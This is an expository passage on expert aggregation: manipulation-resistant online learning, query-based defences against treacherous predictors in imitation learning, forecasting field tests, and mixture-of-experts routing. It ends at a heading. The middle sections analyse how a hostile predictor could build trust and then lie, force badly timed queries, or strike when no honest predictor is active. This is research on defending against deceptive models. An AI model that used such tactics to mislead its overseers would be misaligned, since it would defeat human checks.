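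If a liar criticises a good expert, the expert mainly learns to abstain when that liar returns. A liar who praises a bad expert raises its weight, but the weight stops rising once the aggregator follows that expert on the liar's own decisions, because the expert then no longer appears to beat the aggregator.

Let *k* be the number of decisions each user makes, and α the fraction of users who manipulate. The extra regret per honest user, on top of the ordinary cost of learning, is of order

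$$\sqrt{k\alpha}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 users, 1,000 of whom manipulate, and 1,000 experts, and each user makes 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, a user who learned alone would have a regret of about 26. If the honest users knew each other and pooled their data, each would have a regret of 0.3. Not knowing who is honest adds about √(100 × 0.1) = 3.2, or 0.03 per decision. If each user makes only one decision, the extra regret is 0.32, on a scale where losses run from −1 to 1, so the guarantee is of little use until users have made at least a handful of decisions.

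The method doesn't need an honest majority. If only 100 of the 10,000 users are honest, Christiano's 2016 paper bounds each one's regret at about 22, again ignoring constants. They gain little from pooling, but they aren't much worse off than if they had learned alone.

The guarantee can be stronger if the aggregator can see a social network. In that case, Christiano replaces α with the fraction of honest users' friendships that are with manipulators. This fraction may be much smaller than α, since honest people tend to befriend each other. If it is 0.1%, the extra regret for a single decision falls from 0.32 to 0.03.

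However, the full theorem adds (ln *d*)/*d* to that fraction, where *d* is the number of friends each user has. With 100 friends each, this term is 0.046, much larger than the 0.001, and the extra regret is 0.22. With 1,000 friends each, the extra regret is 0.09. Christiano knows of no statistical reason why the term couldn't shrink to 1/*d*, but it can't disappear, because the network gives no information about the active users if only one member of each circle of friends ever uses the service.

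### Consulting a person when predictors disagree

Christiano's algorithms limit only the total loss, so they still allow a rare disaster. Another approach is to withhold the answer and ask someone trustworthy when credible predictors disagree. This approach grew out of a problem Christiano posed, in which programs predict how a person would answer a question. One of the programs is good, the others may be hostile, and nobody knows which is which. The system has to answer many questions, but the person has time for only a few.

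Christiano suggested searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and putting those to the person. A hostile predictor that behaves well almost everywhere would then lose its credibility the first time the search found one of its lies. Jessica Taylor, who helped construct the market behind logical induction, warned that a hostile predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that would do harm just by being asked, and the search would then put that question to the person.

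Taylor proposed taking the questions in the order they arise. If the predictors with good records broadly agree, the system gives their answer. If they disagree substantially, it asks the person, gives the person's answer and scores every predictor against it. A hostile predictor can then only wait for a suitable question to come up, and a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to be dangerous to ask.

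Christiano was also concerned with systems that build one answer from many smaller ones, where a disagreement could begin almost anywhere. Taylor's method can find the source by comparing the predictors' final answers, then the steps that led to them, and following the disagreement down to the smaller question where it begins. If each question splits into two over 20 levels, there are about a million questions at the bottom, but the search follows a single path.

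A simple case shows why this defeats an expert that builds trust in order to exploit it. Suppose there are 100 predictors that give definite answers, and one of them is never wrong. The system answers when all the remaining predictors agree. When they disagree, it queries the true answer and drops every predictor that was wrong. The system never gives a wrong answer because it needs the good predictor's agreement, and a hostile predictor can't outvote the good one even after a long record of correct answers. Each query eliminates at least one predictor, so there are at most 99 queries.

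### Imitation with queries

Real people don't always give the same answer, so a single surprising answer can't prove a predictor wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deal with this case. An imitator tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and can hand any decision to the demonstrator. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. Each decision then works as follows:

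1. The imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps those whose weight is at least a small fixed fraction of the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above them.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

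The two experts from the eleven-round example can serve as models of a person who answers yes or no. In the eleventh round, the steady model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the liar gives it 0.01. The imitator gives each answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, which is 0.01 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no", and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.59. If the steady model is right, the total probability of "no", including the person's own answers, is 0.64. This is more than the person's 0.40 but much less than the 0.98 that a weighted average would give. An action that the true model rules out completely has probability zero, however much weight the liar has.

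This protection works only if the imitator keeps the true model. The steady model has only 1.7% of the weight in the eleventh round, so a cut-off of 5% would have removed it. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, which somebody has to estimate. A lower cut-off is safer but leads to more queries, because more models have to agree.

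Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns whole sequences of events. If something would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the theorem bounds its probability with the imitator in charge. They also prove that the probability of a query tends to zero.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the environment and does not require it to reset, whereas earlier theory covered only tasks that restart. The theorem's one substantial assumption is that the imitator's list of models, which may be infinite, includes the true model of the demonstrator.

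Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, one of them correct. A client leaves if the choices clearly don't fit their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator consulted the agent an average of about 487 times, and no client left. Clients need a restaurant on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator consulted the agent on about 4% of those. None of the models was designed to deceive, so the example tests the imitator's learning more than its defence against manipulation.

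### The number of queries

The regret theorems depend on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so bad experts do little harm. When a system can query a person, however, each bad predictor may use up one of the person's answers. Christiano gave an example in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post that announced the imitation result. There are 1,000 equally plausible hypotheses and 1,000 dangerous decisions. On each decision, a different hypothesis counts against an action that the other 999 favor. The action would be catastrophic only in the one case where the true hypothesis counts against it. The system can't identify that case in advance, so to be safe it must ask the person all 1,000 times.

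In general, the number of queries can grow as 1/*p*, where *p* is the true hypothesis's prior weight. If a model of a person takes 1,000 bits to describe, *p* could be about 10⁻³⁰¹. A log-loss bound would then be 693, but the number of queries could be about 10³⁰¹, far more than anybody could answer.

Cohen accepted the example and said that the bound in the theorem was even worse than 1/*p*, but he thought such a case was unrealistic. Most wrong hypotheses would fail almost immediately, so each early observation would eliminate a large share of them. The difficult phase would begin only when the remaining hypotheses could all predict well and were choosing when to err. The outcome then depends on how much prior weight the treacherous hypotheses have compared with the true one.

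Kosoy sketched an algorithm that depends on this ratio. It assumes that each hypothesis gives a definite yes or no, that the true one has prior weight of at least δ, and that the hostile ones have at most ε in total. The system discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ, and any that later makes a mistake. It answers if the survivors all agree or if one side leads by more than ε, since hostile hypotheses couldn't have changed which side was ahead. Otherwise it asks. The number of queries is roughly

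$$\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

While the survivors' total weight is well above ε, the system makes a query only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half the total. Once the total nears ε, each query removes at least one hypothesis, and only about ε/δ of them can remain. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this comes to about 107 queries, compared with up to 10,000 if the system required unanimity. The sketch also assumes that a system with no hostile hypotheses would be safe.

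Christiano agreed that this settled the question for people who always answer the same way. For people whose answers vary, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, which is 10,000 in this example. He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the approach would fail. Comparing many hypotheses could also greatly increase the computation needed for each answer. Kosoy was more optimistic that a better prior could keep the ratio small.

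The ratio depends on how much weight a realistic learning system would give to hostile hypotheses, and none of these theorems determines that weight. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano, and explain why they think the arguments fail.

### Badly timed disagreement

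A hostile predictor can still choose when to force a query. In the case with 100 predictors, 99 hostile ones could force 99 interruptions, each when a pause would do the most harm. Taylor suggested searching in advance for likely questions on which the predictors disagree. The search would have to be fairly weak and avoid inspecting the predictors' internal workings, because a powerful search could find the kind of harmful question the proposal was meant to avoid.

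There is a partial answer for an imitator, because a query leads to the action the person would have taken, which the imitator is trying to reproduce anyway. If a driver who takes over at the last second can't avoid a crash, a perfect imitation of that driver will crash too. A hostile model therefore gains nothing from the person's decision, but it may gain from the delay or from a query made when nobody is available. Christiano also raised the possibility that many systems built on the same principle might all stop and wait at once.

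### When no good predictor is awake

If every predictor makes the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the system makes no query. For example, the three holiday specialists who all gave probability 0.1 to events that then happened would never have triggered a query. Random checks help only with repeated mistakes. A system that checks a random 1% of its answers has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 errors, but only a 1% chance of catching a single lie.

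Christiano expected that a better result would have to drop the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list. He mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy developed from incomplete models, but was unsure whether it would work.

Specialists may not satisfy the assumption that one expert is a good model of the whole sequence. In the coin game, Joe and Carl are each reliable on only half the flips, so neither satisfies it. One of the 100 pairs of friends is right throughout, but treating each pair as one expert raises the worst-case limit on queries from 9 for the ten friends to 99.

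Letting specialists sleep avoids this increase, at least if the good ones never make a mistake while awake. Two of the 20 odd-flip and even-flip specialists are good. If the system queries whenever the awake specialists disagree and drops those that were wrong, it needs at most 18 queries. But a good specialist must be awake in every round. Otherwise, a hostile specialist can wait for a round when all the good ones are asleep and answer unopposed. The system could query whenever only a few specialists are awake, but it would then query most often in the domains with the fewest specialists.

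## Field tests of specialist aggregation on forecasting and classification data

The experts in the main field tests are words, weather models and statistical models of electricity demand or influenza, so they have no incentive to misreport. The outcome usually arrives within hours, days or weeks, and most of the experts' domains, such as summer or a news topic, change little from year to year. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues remark in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (2025) that the atmosphere "does not care about our predictions". The tests therefore measure accuracy, and in one case calibration, but not resistance to manipulation.

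### Meetings and headlines

Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, trace specialists to a 1997 paper by Avrim Blum about a program that predicts how a person will schedule meetings. Each of Blum's specialists made a prediction only when a meeting matched a particular combination of facts. His algorithms were more accurate and faster than the decision trees that an existing scheduling assistant used.

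Two years later, Cohen and Singer tested specialists on news headlines in *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization*. They assigned two specialists to each phrase of up to four words. Phrases could have gaps, so "killed" and "IRA" with any one word between them counted as a phrase. One specialist always predicted that the headline belonged to the topic, and the other always predicted that it didn't. Both were active only when their phrase appeared. The algorithm then multiplied the wrong specialist's weight by a fixed number between 0.1 and 0.5, and rescaled the weights of all active specialists to keep their total unchanged. The topic "Ireland" had about 3.6 million specialists, but the computation for each headline depended only on the phrases in it.

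Cohen and Singer trained the system on 319,463 Associated Press headlines and tested it on another 51,991. They compared it with RIPPER, which learns if-then rules, and Rocchio's algorithm, which compares a text's words with a typical profile of the topic. These are the average numbers of errors over nine topics:

| Method | Errors per topic |
|---|---|
| Specialists for phrases of up to four words | 80.3 |
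| RIPPER | 84.6 |
| Rocchio | 91.1 |
| Specialists for single words | 92.3 |

Single-word specialists did no better than Rocchio, so the improvement came from the phrases. Sleeping mattered mainly because it made it computationally feasible to use millions of phrases. The error counts make the results look better than they are, because few headlines belong to any one topic. The phrase specialists found only about half of the relevant headlines, although 81% of those they selected were relevant.

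Results on Reuters stories were mixed. Cohen and Singer scored each method at the point where precision (the share of selected stories that are relevant) equals recall (the share of relevant stories selected). Phrase specialists beat RIPPER on two splits of the stories into training and test sets (0.769 to 0.696 and 0.827 to 0.820) but lost on an older split (0.759 to 0.798).

In a second set of headlines with 20 topics, phrase specialists made slightly more errors than Rocchio on the 12 rarest topics, and most of their gain came from a few common ones. This fits the theory, whose guarantees are weakest for specialists that are rarely awake. However, the regret bound didn't apply to the test headlines, because Cohen and Singer stopped updating the weights after training to make the comparison fair.

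### Electricity demand

Devaine and colleagues kept updating the weights throughout their tests. They had two sets of experts:

- In Slovakia, 35 experts of unknown design forecast hourly demand from 2005 to 2007. The published results cover the hour from 11:00 to 12:00, which gives 1,095 forecasts.
- In France, 24 statistical models forecast half-hourly demand on 320 days in 2007 and 2008. Twelve of them slept through the summer, and eight others slept at times when engineers expected them to do badly, such as near public holidays.

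The simplest successful rule gives each awake expert a weight that grows exponentially with the aggregator's regret against it. It uses the *gradient trick*, which scores experts by whether they would have pulled the combined forecast towards the outcome. If the combined forecast was too high, experts with lower forecasts gain weight, even if they were further from the truth. The aggregator can then compete with the best fixed mix of experts, not just the best single expert. In Slovakia, the trick lowered the error from 30.5 to 28.2 MW when Devaine and colleagues chose the best step size in hindsight.

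A second rule, *fixed share*, also redistributes a little weight among the experts in every round, so an expert with a poor record can regain weight quickly. The errors below are given as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The settings for both rules were chosen from past data only.

| | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the awake experts | 31.1 | 0.724 |
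| Best single expert | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mix | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights with gradient trick | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share, better of two versions | 27.8 | 0.623 |

Fixed share therefore beat the best fixed mix by about 5% in Slovakia and 9% in France. Devaine and colleagues put the French gain at about 15%, but that figure depends on settings chosen in hindsight and on an error of 0.696 for the best fixed mix, which appears in their text, while their table gives 0.683. Fixed share also made large errors less often in France, which matters to an electricity company because a single large error can lead to financial penalties or a blackout.

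The regret theorems explain little of these gains. On the Slovakian data, the theoretical step size for the gradient version was about 5,000 times smaller than the best-performing one. With such a small step, the weights hardly moved, and the rule did no better than a plain average. Devaine and colleagues instead ran many step sizes in parallel and always used the one with the lowest loss so far. They give no theoretical guarantee for this method.

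Abstention also distorted the experts' records, although nobody was trying to manipulate them. Some good Slovakian experts tended to abstain on days when all the active experts did badly, which made the abstainers' average errors look smaller. The best sequence of experts with up to ten switches had an RMSE of 32.1, worse than the best single expert's 30.4, because the sequence had to make a forecast every day. The French experts were instead more active in difficult conditions, so even the best of them appeared worse than a plain average.

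The French test left out public holidays, the days on either side of them, and the period from 21 December to 4 January. It therefore provides little evidence about whether holiday specialists help on holidays.

### Temperature forecasts with biased experts

An electricity company knows when winter and public holidays will come, but a weather service can't know in advance when its usual models will all be too warm. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* therefore trains a separate program to select which specialists to activate.

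The researchers used 11 experts. Six were the raw and statistically corrected forecasts of three weather models. The other five came from an *ensemble*, a set of runs of one model that shows the range of likely temperatures. These five were the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the corrected ensemble forecast. The 10th-percentile expert is too cold on most days by design, but it can be the best one during a cold spell that the other models miss.

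The aggregator was Bernstein Online Aggregation (BOA), which has a second-order regret bound of the kind described earlier. Let *r* be an expert's loss minus the weighted average loss of all the experts, and let η be the step size. In its basic form, BOA updates each weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta r_i-\eta^2 r_i^2}$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The first term rewards experts that did better than average. The second penalises an expert for any difference from the average, good or bad. Suppose η is 0.5 and an expert's *r* alternates between +1 and −1. The first term cancels out over two rounds, but the second multiplies the weight by 0.61. After 20 rounds, the expert has less than 1% of its original weight, before rescaling. The temperature study combines this rule with the gradient trick.

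BOA therefore gives more weight to steady experts, and the biased ones soon lose nearly all of theirs. In December 2021, every expert except the 10% and 30% ones forecast temperatures that were much too warm for Chamonix, in the Alps. BOA kept following the model with the best long-run record, because the cold spell was too short for the 10% and 30% experts to regain weight.

The researchers solved this by letting the biased experts sleep until they were likely to help:

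1. The median expert and the six weather-model forecasts stay awake all the time.
2. Before each forecast, a set of decision trees predicts the error that BOA would make without the biased experts. Its inputs include how much the experts disagree and how far off they were at the start of the forecast period.
3. If the trees predict that BOA will be at least 0.5°C too warm, the 10% and 30% experts wake.
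4. If they predict that it will be at least 0.5°C too cold, the 70% and 90% experts wake.
5. Otherwise, all four biased experts sleep and keep their influence for later.

The trees are trained separately for each weather station and each *lead time* (how far ahead the forecast is made). Once they have 100 past examples, they are retrained before every forecast. If they often activate an expert at the wrong time, BOA lowers that expert's weight, which limits the damage.

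The test covered 33 French stations and 18 lead times of up to 84 hours, with 1,253 forecasts for each combination of station and lead time between March 2020 and September 2023. The researchers had chosen the 0.5°C threshold using separate data. The table compares BOA with and without sleeping experts. The "95% error" is the size that 95% of forecast errors did not exceed.

| | RMSE without → with (°C) | 95% error without → with (°C) |
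|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 1.24 → 1.21 | 2.53 → 2.46 |
| November and December, observed temperature from −1°C to 1°C | 1.45 → 1.29 | 2.53 → 2.15 |
| Chamonix, 48 hours ahead | 1.68 → 1.54 | 3.53 → 3.06 |

The overall gain was small, at about 2%, but the original forecasts were already good. The improvement in RMSE was statistically significant for 36% of the combinations of station and lead time, and the improvement in the 95% error for only 6%. BOA without sleeping experts was never significantly better on either measure. The new version was also slightly better than the best fixed mix of experts in hindsight, whose RMSE was 1.23. The new version was significantly better than the fixed mix for 31% of the combinations, and significantly worse for 23%.

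The larger gains should be interpreted with caution. Chamonix was one of the two stations that benefited most, while Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes tended not to benefit. Near-freezing days are a natural test because forecasters have to decide between rain and snow. But the researchers selected those days by observed temperature, which can favour a method whose forecasts happen to lean towards freezing.

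### When the waking rule is wrong

The decision trees were far from perfect. Their skill score was 0.23, where 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers give a regret bound that takes their mistakes into account. They sort the rounds into nine groups, according to which of three cases the trees predicted (too cold, about right or too warm) and which one occurred. The comparator can switch to a different expert in every round. If *n* is the number of rounds in a group and *r*<sup>max</sup> is the aggregator's largest excess loss over the comparator in any of those rounds, then

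$$R\le\sum_{\hat k=1}^{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} n_{\hat k,k}\;r^{\max}_{\hat k,k},$$

where $\hat k$ is the predicted case and *k* is the actual one.

If the largest excess loss per round is 1 in the correctly classified groups and 4 in the others, then 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds give a bound of 900 + 400 = 1,300. With 200 mistakes, the bound rises to 800 + 800 = 1,600. Each mistake adds 3 to the bound because waking the wrong experts allows a larger error.

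This bound is much weaker than the earlier ones for specialists. It usually grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the trees make no mistakes, and nobody can calculate the largest excess losses until forecasting ends. The bound shows why misclassification matters but doesn't guarantee small regret.

The researchers also estimated how far the system's RMSE of 1.21 could fall. It would drop to 1.08 with perfect classification, and to 0.89 with the actual trees but no error whenever they woke a specialist. The researchers concluded that improving the specialists could help more than improving the classification. But the second estimate assumes perfect temperature forecasts on those days, which no real specialist could provide, so the comparison is biased towards that conclusion.

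Fixed share worked well for electricity but made the temperature forecasts noisier. The researchers suggest that it suits changes that last for some time, whereas a biased temperature expert is often best for only one or a few forecasts.

### Operational use

Météo-France, the French weather service, has used BOA for several years to forecast temperature, according to Pfitzner and colleagues. Its version uses the last 60 days of data. Four times a day, it runs a separate aggregation for each combination of more than 2,500 stations and 32 lead times, or at least 320,000 aggregations a day. In tests by Pfitzner and colleagues, BOA and similar rules were more accurate than the method behind the US National Weather Service's National Blend of Models.

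This is good evidence that expert aggregation is practical on a large scale, but weaker evidence for sleeping experts, which the researchers added in the later study. They say the new version is fast enough for operational use. All 1,253 forecasts for one station and lead time took less than half an hour on one node of a supercomputer.

### Calibration of influenza forecasts

*Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues, 2022) tests whether probabilities are calibrated, although none of its models abstains. The electricity and temperature studies don't test calibration because they combine single-number forecasts. The influenza study combined 27 models from the FluSight Network, a group of teams that forecast influenza for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The models gave probabilities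 for the percentage of doctor's visits that would involve influenza-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, nationally and in each of ten regions.

Wattanachit and colleagues compared the linear pool with the beta-transformed pool described earlier and with a mixture of two such beta pools. They fitted each method to earlier seasons and tested it on the 2016/17 to 2018/19 seasons. The average log loss, with each loss capped at 10, was 3.06 for the linear pool, 3.03 for the beta pool and 3.02 for the mixture. The beta pool therefore gave the outcome about 3% more probability than the linear pool, on geometric average. Versions that gave all 27 models equal weight did worse than those with fitted weights.

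The linear pool's forecasts were too wide, as the theory predicts for calibrated experts. The beta pools corrected this and were better calibrated for forecasts one week ahead. But they tended to forecast too little influenza, and their calibration worsened at longer lead times. No method was calibrated in the three test seasons. The main calibration checks combined all 11 locations, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

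The beta pools were better calibrated on the seasons used to fit them, so they may have captured patterns that didn't last. The 2017/18 season was unusually severe, and every method underestimated influenza to some extent. A linear pool's wider forecasts help in such a season because they leave more probability for extreme outcomes. Wattanachit and colleagues note that health officials who most want to avoid missing a severe season might therefore prefer the linear pool, despite its worse average score.

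## Experiments on routing inside mixture-of-experts networks

A *mixture-of-experts network* is a single neural network whose experts and router learn together from the same errors, whereas the experts in the field tests existed before anybody combined them. Each expert in the network is itself a small network, and nobody assigns it a specialty.

### A gate that learns with its experts

The basic design comes from Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. A *gating network* reads the input, gives each expert a score *x*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

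$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

This conversion is called a *softmax*. Earlier systems trained the experts on the error of their blended output, so each expert learned to correct whatever the others had left over, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues made the experts compete instead, by minimising

$$E=-\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-\frac12\|d-o_i\|^2},$$

where *d* is the correct output and *o*ᵢ is expert *i*'s output. Apart from a constant, this is the log loss of a linear pool of normal distributions, each centred on one expert's output. Minimising it therefore maximises the likelihood of the training data.

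Training then corrects each expert in proportion to its error times the weight Bayes' rule gives it once the correct output is known. Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and their outputs are at distances 1 and 3 from the correct output. Bayes' rule gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so nearly all the correction goes to the better expert. If training instead minimised the gate-weighted average of their squared errors, the worse expert would receive a correction three times as large as the better one's.

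On a task with four vowels, mixtures of four or eight experts classified 90% of new speakers' vowels correctly. Ordinary networks were equally accurate but needed about twice as many passes through the data. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used ten vowels and found a larger difference in accuracy. Given only two sound frequencies per vowel, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of new speakers' vowels and a single network misclassified 23.3%. When the gate also received the speaker's identity, it grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children without labels for these groups. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

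### Running only a few experts

The 1991 network runs every expert on every input, which is too slow with thousands of experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, ran only the *k* experts with the highest scores:

$$y=\sum_i G(x)_i\,E_i(x),\qquad G(x)=\text{softmax}\big(\text{KeepTopK}(H(x),k)\big).$$

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is expert *i*'s output, *H*(*x*) contains the scores plus random noise, and KeepTopK replaces all but the *k* highest scores with −∞.

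Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a token's scores for four experts are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, with *k* = 2 and no noise:

1. The router keeps 2.0 and 1.0.
2. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
3. Experts 1 and 2 process the token, and the layer outputs 0.73 times the first result plus 0.27 times the second.
4. Experts 3 and 4 do no work.

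Shazeer and colleagues compared models that used four experts per word and needed about the same amount of computation. The largest had 4,096 experts, and its *perplexity* was 24% lower than that of comparable models that did not select among experts. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average log loss, so the log loss was about 0.27 lower per word. On a larger dataset, performance improved up to 65,536 experts but was worse with 131,072.

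### How current open-weight models route

In 2026, Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, reported that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard was a mixture of experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) give these settings for three of that year's models:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts |
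|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| Motif 3 | 384 | 8 | 1 |
| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 1 |

*Shared experts* process every token, so the router does not select them. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) also combines routed and shared experts.

Kimi K3's router differs from the 2017 version in two ways. It converts each score *x* separately into a number between 0 and 1, using the *sigmoid* function 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). It then adds a bias to each expert's number when selecting experts, but not when weighting the selected experts' outputs.

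For the token above, the sigmoids are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. Suppose expert 2 has been overused and has a bias of −0.10, while expert 3 has a bias of +0.05. Adding the biases gives them totals of 0.63 and 0.67, so the router selects experts 1 and 3. Rescaling 0.88 and 0.62 to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the sigmoid with another function. In its first few layers, a fixed rule rather than a learned router assigns experts to each token by the token's number in the vocabulary, so the same token always gets the same experts. These experts resemble Freund and colleagues' word specialists, which were active whenever their word appeared.

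### Why a few experts take over

Shazeer and colleagues observed that a router tends to end up sending every input to the same few experts. Those experts get more training, which makes them better, so the router selects them even more often.

This can shut out the better learner. For example, suppose two experts, A and B, start with the same error, and the router always picks the one with the lower error. Each training example reduces A's current error by 1% but would reduce B's by 2%. If A happens to get the first example, it gets all the others too. After 100 examples, A's error is 37% of its starting value. B, which has had no training, would have reached 13% with the same examples.

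No expert here has aims of its own, but the loop still distorts routing, because the router judges merit by current performance, which its own past choices produced. Influence therefore depends on a misleading record, as it does when an expert builds trust in order to exploit it. Regret doesn't reveal the problem because it compares the router with the outputs expert B actually gives, which are bad when B is untrained.

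In Jacobs and colleagues' vowel task, the trained gate used only two or three of the experts. This did no harm because the task needed only a few, and Nowlan and Hinton thought that discarding the surplus helped their mixtures generalise. In a large language model, leaving most experts unused wastes most of the network. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts without balancing the load, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. The model's perplexity was 39.8, compared with about 35.6 when they balanced the load, a difference of 0.11 in log loss per word.

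### Remedies and their costs

Shazeer and colleagues added a *balancing loss* to the training objective. For each expert, they summed the gate weights over a batch of tokens, then penalised the variation between these sums:

$$L=w\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

If four experts have sums of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the penalty is 1.08*w*. If the sums are equal, it is zero. An expert can still receive many tokens with small weights, so a second loss evens out the number of tokens. Either loss alone, or both together, lowered perplexity to between 35.6 and 35.7, even when the penalties varied a hundredfold.

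A balancing loss rewards even use of the experts whether or not it improves predictions. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) tested this with 512 experts, 26 of them active per token. A very light balancing loss, combined with a penalty on large router scores, slightly outperformed a network with the same amount of computation that was *dense*, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. Pushing the router to use many experts didn't improve the prediction loss and often made it worse. With only the penalty on large scores, the model effectively used 28 experts, so nearly every token went to the same ones, yet its prediction loss stayed close to the dense network's.

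*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for a small emotion-recognition model. Changing the router's inputs raised the effective number of experts per sample from 1.88 to 3.25 without significantly changing accuracy. Both studies were small, but they suggest that how evenly a model uses its experts is a poor measure of whether routing works.

A *capacity limit* is the maximum number of tokens an expert accepts from each batch. If 1,000 tokens each go to one of ten experts, an even share is 100, and a limit 25% higher lets each expert take 125. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, the 175 tokens over the limit skip the layer or go to an expert with a lower score. A token's treatment then depends partly on which other tokens are in the batch.

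Another method reverses the selection, so that each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this *expert choice*, as opposed to *token choice*. If every expert takes the same number of tokens, the load is exactly even, but some tokens may go to several experts and others to none. The method also compares tokens across a whole text, which is awkward when a model writes one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

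The biases in Kimi K3's router belong to a fourth method, which balances the load mainly without an extra loss. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard update:

$$b_i\leftarrow b_i+\eta\,\text{sign}(\bar n-n_i),$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens expert *i* received and *n̄* is the average. An underused expert's bias rises by η, and an overused expert's falls by η. In the earlier example, experts 2 and 3 have sigmoids of 0.73 and 0.62. If η is 0.001 and both biases start at zero, expert 3 overtakes expert 2 after about 55 updates.

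Balancing the load with biases doesn't change the training objective, but the router still sends some tokens to experts with lower scores. The biases balance the load over whole batches, so a single text can still overload a few experts. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 therefore keep a small balancing loss within each text. Counting tokens over larger batches gives steadier estimates and lets experts specialise more, but may require more communication between machines.

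The step size η is another setting to tune. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Kimi K3 avoids it with *quantile balancing*, which computes each bias directly from the distribution of the router's scores. Motif 3 combines biases, balancing losses whose strength varies by layer, and random noise in the router that fades during training.

The bias formula uses the number of tokens an expert receives but not its accuracy, so an expert that is idle because it is inaccurate gets the same boost as one that is idle by chance. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes adding a measure of each expert's current reliability to the router, but reports only small-scale tests.

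### What the experts specialise in

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts mostly do narrower jobs than handling a whole subject such as law or chemistry, and that these jobs vary with depth. In its examples, experts in early layers deal with prefixes, suffixes and stems, and those in middle layers with syntax. One expert in the 15th layer of the ERNIE model responds to connecting words such as "and", "or" and "that". The experts closest to topic specialists, which retrieve knowledge about particular subjects, are mostly in the middle and later layers. Experts in the last layers enforce formatting.

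*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) measures how the topic of a text affects which experts are most useful. To shrink a model, the researchers selected the eight most useful experts in each layer, repeating the selection with text from different domains. On average, 4.33 of the eight were the same for every domain. Changing the domain replaced about a quarter of the selected experts but changed the smaller model's final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

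Most domains therefore share many of their experts, so nobody can check a model's calibration in a domain such as medicine by finding a single medical expert and testing it.

### Stability under small changes

Top-*k* selection has a sharp cut-off, so a tiny change in the scores can replace one expert with another. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) links such switches to high *entropy* in the router's scores, meaning that the router spreads its weight across many experts.

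Li and Wicker added random noise to the inputs of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and compared the experts selected before and after. They divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either, so two sets of four that share three experts score 0.6. The average score was 0.94 with the weakest noise and 0.53 with the strongest, which was ten times as strong. Their own router, described below, raised the score under the strongest noise to 0.61.

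Switching experts doesn't necessarily change the model's answer if the experts do similar work. Shazeer and colleagues thought the sharp cut-off could cause problems in theory but saw none in practice. Li and Wicker's overlap scores measure how often the selection of experts changes, but not how often the model's answer does.

### Calibration of the whole network

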